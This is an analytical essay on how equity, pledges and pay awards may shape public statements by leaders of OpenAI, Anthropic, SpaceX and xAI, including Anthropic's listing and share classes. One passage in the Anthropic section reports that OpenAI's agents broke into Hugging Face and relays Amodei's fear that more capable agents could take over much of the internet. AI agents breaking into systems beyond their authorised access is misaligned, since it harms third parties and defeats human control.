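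Brockman's political donations are easier to compare with his stake. He and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) that backs pro-AI candidates for Congress. The group said they would give another $25 million in 2026. Brockman owns about 3.5 percent of OpenAI, so he would recover a $25 million donation if it raised the company's value by about $710 million, which is less than a tenth of one percent. Friendlier laws could plausibly be worth that much to OpenAI. Altman has only a small indirect interest in the company, so he would recover much less of such a donation from the same increase.

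Brockman said he had given the money in a personal capacity. OpenAI employees criticised the donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. In May 2026, Brockman said he did not agree with all of the group's spending decisions. In June, ten days after OpenAI publicly stated that no outside political group spoke for it, he told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" about the distraction and had "no plans to donate more at this time" (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI’s Greg Brockman drops his second $25m gift*).

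Pressure from colleagues is a likelier reason for that reversal than the value of Brockman's stake. OpenAI was worth more in June 2026 than when he first gave, so he had more to gain from favourable laws and more reason to keep giving. In July, a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance, which later credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI for his decision. But a shareholder could also have stopped giving to protect the company, since researchers who are angry with its leaders may leave. The stake is therefore a poor explanation of either the donation or the decision not to repeat it, because it could explain both.

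Altman has been openly reluctant to take OpenAI public and has said that he is "0%" excited about running a public company (Rogelberg, 2026, *Sam Altman was ‘0%’ excited to be a CEO of a public company*). In June 2026, OpenAI nevertheless filed confidentially for a stock market listing. It said that it had not decided on timing and that "it may be a while" (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). Altman has since ruled out a listing in 2026 and told Vanity Fair that OpenAI was in no rush.

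Waiting for a listing costs Altman very little personally. Brockman, however, could sell only a thousandth of his stake in a tender offer with the $30 million cap that applied in October 2025. A listing would eventually give him a market for the rest, though a later one might bring a higher price. His public views on the timing are not well documented, so the two men's incentives differ, but it is not known whether they disagree.

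### What their agreement can and cannot show

Altman and Brockman gave nearly identical defences at the trial, despite their very different stakes. Brockman pointed to the nonprofit's wealth, and Altman testified that nothing else he could have done would have put $200 billion into a nonprofit, according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids* (2026). This similarity does not show that equity is irrelevant, because they were defendants in the same case and senior colleagues usually follow a common line. Both may also believe what they say. Anyone who helped found OpenAI in 2015, when it had no shares to offer, probably already thought that advanced AI was possible and important.

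Altman is also a poor example of someone with nothing to gain. His investments in energy and chips could rise in value if AI companies continue to expand, so he and Brockman could have similar financial incentives despite their different holdings. A better comparison would use a chief executive with no shares in OpenAI, its suppliers or its customers.

A desire for power could have a similar effect. When Vanity Fair asked Altman whether he did the job for power, he said that this "would be closer to true" and that he wanted the most interesting and most impactful job in the world. In court, he acknowledged that around 2017 he had thought about running for governor of California. A person who wants influence over a technology benefits when the company building it grows, even without shares. An audience that discounts Brockman's optimism because of his $30 billion should therefore be careful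 about fully trusting Altman's.

Personal loyalty may matter as well. Musk's lawyers argued that financial ties had led Brockman to support Altman. The family office share is some evidence for that, but its $10 million value, even if it had grown since 2017, is small compared with the equity he risked when he resigned over Altman's dismissal in 2023. Friendship seems at least as likely to explain his support.

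Brockman and Altman differ in some of the ways the price incentive predicts. Brockman, who owns shares, gave $25 million to a pro-AI political group and is known for confident forecasts. Altman, who owns none, talks more about danger and is relaxed about a falling share price. This is weak evidence because it covers only two people, who also have different jobs. Watching one person over time would be more informative. If OpenAI gave Altman shares, researchers could compare what he said about risk before and after, provided they accounted for other changes.

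### Is a leader without shares less accountable?

Ten Republican state attorneys general raised this concern in May 2026, when they asked the SEC to scrutinise OpenAI's listing documents. They wrote that Altman's finances have "only limited alignment with OpenAI's financial performance" because he has no direct equity. They also accused him of "a history of self-dealing", which he denies. According to Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026), they argued that state pension funds would probably become "forced buyers" of OpenAI's shares through pooled investments after a listing. If OpenAI then made a bad deal, the funds would share the losses and Altman would bear almost none of them.

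This is an extreme case of Jensen and Meckling's agency problem, because the manager's share of the company, α, is close to zero. OpenAI's structure may add to the concern, because a charity controls its board. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that ordinary investors would be hurt most if the company's duty to its mission conflicted with their returns.

Altman replies that this order of priorities is deliberate. In 2024, a source told Fortune that when investors worried about his lack of equity, Altman had been telling them not to invest if they did not understand his "intrinsic motivation." He told Vanity Fair that OpenAI would remind prospective shareholders that the mission comes first. He said "Then it falls" when asked what would happen if the share price fell because the company missed its profit targets.

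This defence is reasonable for public statements. A chief executive with no shares would lose none of his own fortune by announcing that a model is too dangerous to release. If the announcement cut OpenAI's value by 10 percent, Brockman would lose about $3 billion on paper. Shareholders would still have some protection, because a board can dismiss a chief executive whether or not he owns shares. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, though its quick reversal shows that this power has limits.

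The defence is much weaker for business deals. Altman owns about 31 percent of Helion, if the two reported figures use the same valuation. If OpenAI overpaid Helion by $100 million for electricity, he would gain about $31 million through Helion and lose almost nothing through OpenAI. Giving him 7 percent of OpenAI would reduce his net gain only to about $24 million. He would have to own as large a fraction of OpenAI as of Helion, or sell his Helion shares, to eliminate the gain.

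Giving Altman equity in OpenAI would therefore protect its shareholders less than strict recusal and full disclosure would. After Altman's return in 2023, the new board created an audit committee to review conflicts of interest among directors and officers. The House Oversight Committee wrote in May 2026 that OpenAI had not disclosed the details, and asked the company for the audit committee's documents and a briefing.

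## Anthropic's founders, their pledges and the stock listing

Anthropic's seven co-founders have large and almost identical shareholdings, whereas Sam Altman runs OpenAI without directly owning shares in it. The Anthropic founders can give away nearly all of their shares and still control most shareholder votes. Anthropic described these arrangements in the prospectus it filed in October 2026, a few weeks after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called on the industry to slow down.

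### Seven nearly equal stakes

The seven founders left OpenAI to start Anthropic in January 2021. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists their holdings from the prospectus. They range from 231.8 million shares for Sam McCandlish, the chief architect, to 244.2 million for Tom Brown, the chief compute officer. Dario Amodei has 240.6 million, and his sister Daniela, the president and board chair, has slightly more. The other three founders are Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark and Chris Olah. Together the seven own about 10 percent of the company.

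Anthropic also pays the founders equally. *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) reports that each of the Amodeis received a salary of $654,167 in 2025, which the company raised to $1.4 million in July 2026. The salary hardly matters to them, since founders "can just live off the wealth of the equity they already own", as Courtney Yu of the pay data firm Equilar told Reuters (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year*).

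In February 2026, Anthropic granted each of the Amodeis about 1.4 million stock options and 2.4 million restricted stock units (RSUs). It added 537,000 RSUs in July. The RSUs vest quarterly over several years after the listing if the holder stays at the company. The other five founders probably received the same grants, because all seven have the same number of options and RSUs vesting by late November.

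These grants are what Amodei could most easily lose by leaving or being dismissed. They come to about 4.3 million shares, equal to 1.8 percent of the shares he already holds. At the $83 a share that investors paid in the November listing, the grants are worth at most $360 million, and somewhat less after he pays to exercise the options. His whole stake is worth about $20 billion at that price.

The threat of forfeiting the grants therefore gives Amodei a weaker incentive than the share price does. Losing all of the 2026 grants would cost him about as much as a 1.8 percent fall in the share price. The shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and closed the next day at $88.30, which reduced the value of his stake by about $5.5 billion. That loss was about 15 times the grants' maximum value at the listing price.

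### Control without ownership

Anthropic has five classes of ordinary shares. The table is based on the descriptions in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains the prospectus, and in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
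| F | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1% of general votes | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | None |
| E | Staff other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |

Class F consists of a single share. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, and if no majority agrees, its votes split the same way as the Class A votes. The share lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the founders' company. Including their Class A shares, the founders hold roughly 60 percent of the votes for now.

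Founders normally lose votes when they sell or give away shares, but an Anthropic founder could give away 98 percent of their shares and keep the same say over Class F. New share issues cannot dilute that say either. The prospectus says buyers of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes.

The founders' votes do not fully protect Amodei's job as chief executive, because the trust chooses most of Anthropic's board, and the board can dismiss him. The trust's members are meant to have no financial interest in the company. One of its five seats is vacant. The current members are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

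The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together, and that it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The first limit is more relevant to equity incentives. OpenAI's independent directors had no shares in 2023, but they gave in when staff threatened to leave. Anthropic's staff have a formal role in overruling the trust, and most of them own equity whose value they may want to protect.

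*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that staff lose their Class E stock if they go to work for a rival. The forfeiture takes away only votes, because Class E stock has no economic value.

### What the pledges change

Each founder has pledged to give 80 percent of their Anthropic shares to charity, but the pledges are not legally binding. By the end of September, Amodei had put 4.6 million shares, about 2 percent of his total, into donor-advised funds. These are accounts held at a charity, and donors give up ownership of what they contribute but can still recommend which causes receive the money. Amodei also kept the right to vote those shares.

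If Amodei keeps his pledge in full, his $20 billion stake will leave him with $4 billion. A 1 percent rise in the share price adds $200 million to the whole stake, of which $40 million would be his to keep and $160 million would go to causes he chooses. How much the pledge weakens his price incentive depends on how much he cares about those causes:

value to him of a 1 percent rise = $200 million × (0.2 + 0.8 × k)

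Here k is how much he values a dollar for his chosen causes compared with a dollar for himself. The rise is worth $40 million to him if k is zero, $120 million if k is a half, and the full $200 million if k is one. People who plan to give away most of their fortune presumably care a lot about where it goes. The more a founder cares about those causes, the less the pledge reduces their reason to want a high share price.

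If the founders keep their pledge, personal greed becomes a less convincing explanation for what they say. The pledge may also affect their timing, because US donors who give listed shares to charity can usually deduct the market value on the day of the gift, within limits. A founder planning a large gift therefore has some of the same reasons as a seller to want a high price that day.

Charities that receive the shares would also gain from a higher price until they sold them. Some might work on AI policy or safety, and could hesitate to criticise Anthropic if they depended on its founders for money. None of the founders is known to have used a gift to discourage criticism, but the 80 percent pledge does not prevent it.

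Giving shares away also reduces how much money a founder loses by putting safety ahead of profit. Suppose Anthropic gives up $10 billion of value by delaying a product. A founder who owns 1.4 percent of the company would lose $140 million now, but only $28 million after giving away 80 percent of the shares. That could free the founders to act on their warnings, but they would also lose less from a bad decision that outside shareholders could not overturn.

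### What Amodei said in September

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. His two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, which is known as recursive self-improvement, and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

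Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei acknowledged that critics had responded to the company's warnings by accusing it of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture, or shaping rules to suit itself.

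The next day, CBS broadcast an interview in which Amodei said, "We need to slow down," under a headline about AI risks that read, "For too long the industry lied" (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). Amodei had worked in that industry for twelve years, including at OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What the prospectus says about danger

In its prospectus, published on 26 October, Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO*, 2026). The risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus, according to Mills's *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026).

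Anthropic also told investors that its safety positions could hurt the business. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes its warning of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". It listed damage to Amodei's reputation as another risk, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The company evidently thinks that what people think of him can affect its value.

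Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down the danger, despite the length of the section. He complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats controlling AI systems mostly as an ordinary technical matter. He also thinks it understates how much the company is willing to spend or give up for safety. In his view, Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible.

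Amodei wrote in September that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all", but Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making it the core of the business plan, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic wants everyone to slow down but will not do so alone. Still, an investor reading the prospectus and a worried citizen reading Amodei would get quite different impressions of what the company intends to do.

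### How far securities law explains the tone

Securities law explains some of the difference between the essay and the prospectus. A company must tell investors in its prospectus what could make the shares a bad investment, so it covers lawsuits and lost customers at length, even if extinction would matter far more to everyone else. If the prospectus is misleading, buyers can sue the company, its directors and the officers who signed, so lawyers tend to prefer cautious, repetitive language and to avoid predictions that could prove wrong.

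But the law gives companies little reason to understate a danger, since investors usually sue over risks a company hid. Anthropic could have explained the risk of extinction at greater length. Evan Hubinger, who leads work at the company on making AI systems behave as intended, had publicly put the risk above 10 percent over the next ten years. Anthropic does not have to share his estimate, but readers might have expected a fuller discussion.

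The treatment may also be brief because of a wish to sell shares at a good price. Lawyers' habits could also explain it, and nobody outside the company has seen the earlier drafts.

The State of AI, a newsletter, argued before the filing that Anthropic had taken little risk in talking about existential risk, because the subject set it apart from its competitors. Repeating the warning in a prospectus would be riskier, since officers and directors would have to sign it. Anthropic did include the warning in its prospectus, so it was willing to repeat it where it could face legal liability. But a general statement that the technology "could" be catastrophic is hard to prove false.

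### Are the warnings marketing?

Critics say Anthropic's warnings are good for business because they make its product sound powerful. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) calls existential risk the company's marketing department. He also thinks slowing frontier AI development would protect the companies already in the lead, and he found the timing of the September essay suspicious.

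The essay's timing is weak evidence that the listing prompted it, because the essay also came about two months after the Hugging Face attack and days after Jacob Coxon's resignation. Either event could have prompted it even if no listing had been planned. Limits on the leading companies might also help weaker competitors catch up.

The second accusation is that Anthropic's actions contradict its public positions. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes claims that the company lobbied against strong regulation, including whistleblower protections, while presenting itself as a supporter of oversight. The post also accuses Anthropic of quietly weakening its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will use as its models become more capable.

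*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* adds that Anthropic's valuation was higher each time it loosened the policy. The same is true of almost anything the company did more than once, because its valuation rose quickly for years. The changes themselves are better evidence than their timing. SaferAI, which grades AI companies' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 after a revision in October 2024.

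These accusations partly conflict. A company that wanted regulation to keep out competitors would have little reason to fight strong rules, unless it wanted mild ones that it could easily meet. In *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people*, the computer scientist Cal Newport offers a third explanation that does not rely on money. He guesses that leaders such as Amodei and Altman believe in a kind of technological salvation, in which superintelligent AI will either heal the world or destroy it.

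Defenders point to the harm Anthropic has suffered for its principles. *AI, at a Crossroads* describes how Amodei refused to give the US Defense Department unlimited rights to use Claude, the company's AI model, for autonomous warfare and mass domestic surveillance. The Trump administration labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and barred Pentagon contractors from using Claude. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) also suggests that some investors might value the shares less because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its mission against shareholders' interests.

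The Pentagon dispute is good evidence that Amodei will sometimes risk revenue for a principle. It is weaker evidence about his warnings of catastrophe, because the dispute was over contract terms. The refusal may also have helped the company with other customers and with recruits. Amodei has written that many people join Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. By his account, a reputation for safety has commercial benefits, and he deliberately uses them to influence competitors.

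### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Amodei has said that he began working on AI risk in 2016, years before he had shares in Anthropic. He therefore probably believes his warnings, but he could also find them useful. Testing whether the business benefit shapes what he says would require cases in which his beliefs and his self-interest would lead him to say different things.

In an essay published after the listing, Amodei opposed a broad federal ban on stricter state rules and said that obeying AI laws should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company that cared only about profit would normally want the opposite on both points. But Amodei risked little by publishing an essay, and what Anthropic's lobbyists say in private about bills that might pass would be better evidence. If they tried to weaken rules that Amodei praised in public, the critics' case would be much stronger.

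Another test is whether Anthropic delays a product when its competitors do not. Amodei wrote in September that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Calling for such a slowdown costs Anthropic little compared with slowing down alone. Amodei has claimed that the company gave up revenue or part of its lead "at many points". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing at a short-term cost, but says that at other times it does not. Outsiders could check Amodei's claim if Anthropic published the date of each decision and an estimate of the lost revenue.

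Researchers can now also see how Anthropic's share price reacts to a warning. If the price consistently fell after warnings, allowing for movements in the rest of the market, that would support the claim that warnings are costly. A rise would show that warnings can be profitable, though not that Amodei made them for that reason. Internal messages would be more direct evidence of motive, as Greg Brockman's diary was at OpenAI, because they would show whether Anthropic's staff had planned warnings around sales targets or the share sale.

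### Limits on speech before the listing

Companies preparing to list have a legal reason to limit what they say publicly. US law bars them from offering shares to the public before they file a registration statement, and publicity that raises interest in the shares can count as an offer. Rule 135 lets them publish a brief notice with a few basic facts. Anthropic used the rule in June 2026 to announce its confidential draft registration statement, according to Your AI Reference's *Anthropic confidentially files draft S-1 with SEC* (2026).

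Another SEC rule protects statements made more than 30 days before the public filing, if they do not mention the offering and the company takes reasonable steps to stop them from spreading further during those 30 days. Amodei's essay appeared 44 days before the filing and the CBS interview 43 days before. After the filing, executives could speak to investors, but the law still restricted written offers outside the prospectus. When Anthropic (2026) announced the price of its shares in November, it added the usual statement that the notice was not an offer to sell them.

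These rules make silence hard to interpret. If Amodei had stopped giving warnings in late October, he might have been protecting the share price or following his lawyers' advice. The rules are mainly meant to limit promotion, but a statement that Anthropic's next model will be frighteningly capable could be both a warning and a promotion.

### The price and the founders' sales

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above the $70 to $78 range it had proposed eight days earlier. The company sold 956 million new shares for about $79 billion before costs, and existing shareholders sold another 23,648,646 for just under $2 billion.

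Each of Anthropic's seven founders very probably sold 3,378,378 shares. The October prospectus named all seven as sellers but left the amounts blank, and the price announcement does not name the sellers. However, the total divides exactly into seven lots of that size, and each lot would have been worth $250 million at $74, the middle of the proposed price range. Each lot was about 1.4 percent of a founder's stake and brought in about $280 million before fees at the final price.

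The founders sold so few shares that they had little reason to exaggerate, according to the earlier model of when an overstatement is profitable. Suppose hype had raised the listing price by $5 a share but cut the shares' long-run value by $2 each. Each founder would have gained $17 million on the shares they sold, plus about $67 million from their 1.4 percent share of the extra $4.8 billion the company raised from new investors. But they would have lost about $475 million on the shares they kept.

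The calculation applies only to hype that later damages the company. If a warning or forecast raises the share price and doesn't later harm the company, the founders gain from it however few shares they sell.

### The lock-up and the staff

The founders were not included in the early release that let staff and other insiders sell on the first day of trading. It covered up to 10 percent of the group's locked-up holdings, subject to other conditions (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market*, 2026). Anyone who sold at the opening price of $111.50 received about a third more per share than the founders did.

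More shares become available for sale on fixed dates, as MarketWatch sets out:

- 303 million on 15 December
- 303 million on 5 January
- 353 million on 19 January
- 353 million on 2 February

Another 1.7 billion follow shortly after the company reports its full-year results. The four dates depend only on the prospectus date, so earnings reports would not confound a test of whether good news clusters just before those dates. However, four dates are too few for a firm conclusion.

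The founders' quarterly vesting dates would be even less useful. Each instalment is tiny compared with the shares a founder already owns, so it would hardly change how much the founder could sell.

### Public messages since the listing

Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), on 30 November, eleven days after trading began. He repeated that the industry needed to slow down and proposed five principles for legislation, including embedded evaluators and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A binding speed limit would restrict what Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's core business plan, though it would restrict competitors too.

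He still discussed the subject after Anthropic had public shareholders, and his proposals were more specific than in September. He also reassured readers that, with the right choices, the risks could become "very small", and he called a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable". Investors would probably welcome both statements. But he had already said in September that slowing down did not mean halting the training of new models, so his opposition to a pause predates the listing.

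Some people who share Amodei's concerns wanted stronger action. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argued that making the risks very small would require many years of slowdown, and probably an agreement with China. He wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. Mowshowitz supported Amodei's positions on state laws and lawsuits but thought that even Anthropic's safety standards were far too low.

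One essay is not enough to show whether the listing has changed what Amodei says, and he wrote it while the company still had reason to be careful. Dealers must give buyers a prospectus for 25 days after an offering like this one, and lawyers often advise executives to limit publicity until that period ends. For Anthropic, it ends around 13 December, two days before the first dated lock-up release.

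## Elon Musk's market-value awards at SpaceX and xAI

Elon Musk, the founder and chief executive of SpaceX, earns his newest grants only if he stays at the company and it hits targets, whereas Anthropic's founders only have to stay at theirs. In early 2026, a few months before SpaceX listed, its board granted him about 1.3 billion restricted shares. They depend on the company's market value and on two feats of engineering that nobody has come close to achieving. The terms appear in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the 3 June version of its prospectus.

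### Pay that vests on targets

Performance-vested equity vests only when a company meets a stated target. If it misses the target, the holder gets nothing, however long they stay.

Some targets are operational. Bret Johnsen, SpaceX's finance chief, holds options that vest in blocks when the cost of putting a ton into orbit has fallen by 50, 80 and 90 percent from its April 2022 level. Other targets are based on market value, the share price multiplied by the number of shares. Because an interview can move a share price within minutes but can't lower launch costs, pay tied to market value gives an executive an extra reason to care how investors react to what they say.

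### The Mars award and the data-centre award

Musk can already vote the shares in his two awards, but he cannot sell them until they vest. Each block vests only if SpaceX reaches a market-value milestone and also meets the added condition.

| | Mars award | Data-centre award |
|---|---|---|
| Granted | 13 January 2026 | 23 March 2026 |
| Restricted shares | 1 billion | 302 million |
| Market-value milestones | 15, from $500 billion to $7.5 trillion | 12, from $1.065 trillion to $6.565 trillion |
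| Shares per milestone | About 66.7 million | About 25.2 million |
| Added condition | A permanent human colony on Mars with at least one million inhabitants | Data centres away from Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of compute per year |
| Deadline | None | None |

The world's power stations together produce about 3.5 terawatts on average. The data-centre condition says "per year" even though a terawatt already measures a rate of energy use, so the phrase might refer to capacity that SpaceX adds each year. The board decides whether SpaceX has met the condition, and its decision is final.

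To value the awards, SpaceX considered periods of 10 to 50 years and settled on 30, by which time Musk would be in his mid-eighties. In its accounts for March 2026, it called both added conditions improbable and recorded no expense for either award.

Musk's Mars award stops vesting if he leaves, under SpaceX's *Class B Restricted Stock Award Agreement* (2026). But only a majority of the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, can remove him from the board or his leadership posts, and he holds about 92 percent of them. The risk of forfeiture might keep another executive quiet, but it hardly applies to him.

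The restricted shares are Class B too, so they strengthen Musk's control long before any of them vest. SpaceX expected him to have 82.4 percent of the votes after the listing. The share counts in the prospectus suggest he would have had about 78 percent without the awards.

### How xAI became part of SpaceX

xAI, Musk's AI company, bought his social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026. Berg (2026), in *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger*, reported that the aim was to launch data centres into space. The merger valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to Fortune (2026).

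Musk was on both sides of the merger between SpaceX and xAI. SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026) records that xAI's "sole director" approved the deal. Musk was on xAI's board until the merger, so he must have been that director. SpaceX's directors approved the deal unanimously.

xAI's staff could exchange each vested share for 0.1433 of a SpaceX share or for $75.46 in cash. The two were worth the same at the merger price. A person with 10,000 vested xAI shares could take $754,600, or SpaceX shares that became 7,165 shares after a five-for-one split in May. At the expected listing price of $135, those shares would be worth about $967,000. People who took the cash gave up that gain but no longer depended on SpaceX's share price. SpaceX spent about $2.4 billion buying out current and former xAI staff.

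Unvested stock units and options became SpaceX units and options on the same vesting terms, but their value then depended mostly on the company's rocket and satellite businesses.

Musk's own xAI award depended the most on persuading investors. In November 2025, xAI promised him shares worth 1 percent of the company at each of 12 valuations, from $213 billion to $1.313 trillion. The first block would be worth $2.13 billion. The award required reaching the valuation, raising at least $2 billion of new money from investors, and continued service, but no technical result. A founder could meet the valuation and funding terms by convincing a few investors in a private funding round.

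xAI signed an agreement to sell new shares 23 days after making the award, so the first milestone may have been within sight from the start. The company reached it before the merger, and Musk received 25.2 million SpaceX shares, worth about $3.4 billion at $135 each.

He gave up those shares in March 2026, when he agreed to replace the xAI award with the data-centre award. SpaceX's *Class B Restricted Stock Award Agreement* (2026), dated 23 March, ended the old award. The new one has 12 blocks of almost exactly the same size, but none can vest without the data centres in space. Musk gained votes he could use immediately in exchange for shares he might have been able to sell within years.

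### One milestone, worked through

If SpaceX has 13 billion shares, roughly its number at listing, its share price must reach about $154 to meet the $2 trillion milestone in the Mars award. Musk owns about 5 billion shares apart from the restricted ones. This example also assumes, for now, that the Mars colony already exists.

| Rise in SpaceX's value | Gain on Musk's existing shares | Value of newly vested shares | Total |
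|---|---|---|---|
| $1.80 trillion to $1.81 trillion | $3.8 billion | None | $3.8 billion |
| $1.99 trillion to $2.00 trillion | $3.8 billion | $10.3 billion | $14.1 billion |

A confident forecast that adds $10 billion to SpaceX's value is worth nearly four times as much to Musk when the company's value is just below the milestone as when it is further away. After SpaceX passes the milestone, the next one is $500 billion away, so the extra incentive disappears for a while.

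A company can weaken this effect by requiring the value to last. Tesla's 2018 award to Musk counted a milestone only if the company's average value over both six months and 30 days had reached it. Under SpaceX's contracts, the closing price on a single trading day is enough, and the board can certify the market value and the added condition on different dates. A milestone therefore seems to count even if the share price falls the next day, so a short-lived gain like those in the vesting-month research could qualify.

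SpaceX's measured value can also rise without an increase in the share price. The restricted shares count as outstanding, and at $135 each they add about $176 billion. Issuing shares to buy another company would add more. Fortune (2026) noted that SpaceX had added a warning to its prospectus that it might issue "a significant amount of equity" in future deals, which some observers took as a hint that it would buy Tesla.

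The board may raise the milestones after an acquisition, and it did so for xAI. The merger made SpaceX 25 percent more valuable, and the board raised the steps in the Mars award by 25 percent, from $400 billion to $500 billion. But the contract does not require the board to raise the milestones after another acquisition.

Some of the market-value milestones were easy to meet. At $135 a share, SpaceX would be worth about $1.77 trillion, already above three milestones in the Mars award and two in the data-centre award. After the listing, Fortune (2026) valued Musk's existing stake at about $825 billion, which implies a company worth more than $2.1 trillion, enough to pass one more milestone in each award.

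### Why talk alone cannot release the shares

The example assumed a colony on Mars. If Musk instead sees a 1 percent chance of SpaceX building one while he still works there, the $10.3 billion block is worth about $103 million to him, compared with the $3.8 billion gain on his existing shares. Even that figure is too high, because a company that had settled a million people on Mars would probably be worth over $2 trillion anyway, so passing the market-value milestone early would gain him little.

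Musk's ordinary shares therefore give him a far stronger incentive to raise the share price than the awards do. But a temporary rise from hype would gain him little unless he or the company sold shares while the price was high. SpaceX planned to sell 556 million new shares in its listing, so each extra dollar on the share price would bring in another $556 million from new investors. Musk would get more than a third of that benefit through his stake.

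The added conditions restrain Musk only as long as they stay in the contracts, which he and SpaceX can amend in writing. In January 2026, for example, SpaceX replaced the cash-flow target in one of Johnsen's awards with an earnings target, and in 2025, X's staff awards lost a condition requiring a listing or sale. The change to Musk's xAI award made its terms harder to meet, but a board could also make them easier.

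SpaceX can claw back the restricted shares under its recovery policy, but it may not use that policy to single Musk out unless the law or the stock exchange requires it. Clawbacks rarely apply to mistaken forecasts, so a fraud case is the more relevant legal threat.

In 2018, the SEC accused Musk of misleading investors by posting that he had funding to take Tesla private. He settled without admitting or denying the allegation, paid $20 million, gave up Tesla's chairmanship for three years and agreed to have certain posts about Tesla approved in advance. In March 2026, a jury found him liable to Twitter shareholders for two statements he made in May 2022. He was buying the company at the time, so a lower share price could have helped him renegotiate. The jury rejected the shareholders' claims about a third statement and a wider scheme. Musk was still contesting the verdict when SpaceX filed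 its June prospectus.

### Musk's forecasts and what followed

SpaceX's value depends heavily on investors' expectations, which gives Musk's forecasts unusual weight. The company lost $4.9 billion in 2025 on revenue of $18.67 billion, and a valuation of $1.75 trillion is about 94 times that revenue. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) concluded that the listing rested more on expected growth and investors' deference to Musk than on the current business.

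| Date | What Musk forecast | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | SpaceX would probably launch people to Mars in 2024 | Nobody has gone |
| 2019 | Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | It had none that year |
| April 2024 | AI would be smarter than the smartest human, probably in 2025 and within two years | Disputed, because people disagree about how to test it |
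| February 2026 | Space would be the cheapest place to run AI within two to three years | Not yet due |

The February forecast came with the xAI merger, about three weeks after the Mars award and seven weeks before the data-centre award. The prospectus added a plan to put AI computing satellites into orbit by 2028, according to Longport. These forecasts helped justify the merger and the listing price, and investors will not know for a year or more whether the forecasts were right.

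One of Musk's shorter-term claims has already proved wrong. After SpaceX agreed to rent computing capacity to Anthropic, he rejected suggestions that low use of xAI's chatbot, Grok, had left it with spare capacity. He said that Colossus 2, the company's newest data centre, would serve only its own AI products. SpaceX later sold capacity there to a competitor, Reflection AI, in a $6.3 billion deal, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX Turns to Reflection AI in $6.3B Compute Deal*. Musk's claim made demand for Grok look stronger, which suited him as a shareholder, but he may also have believed it and changed his plans when a good offer arrived.

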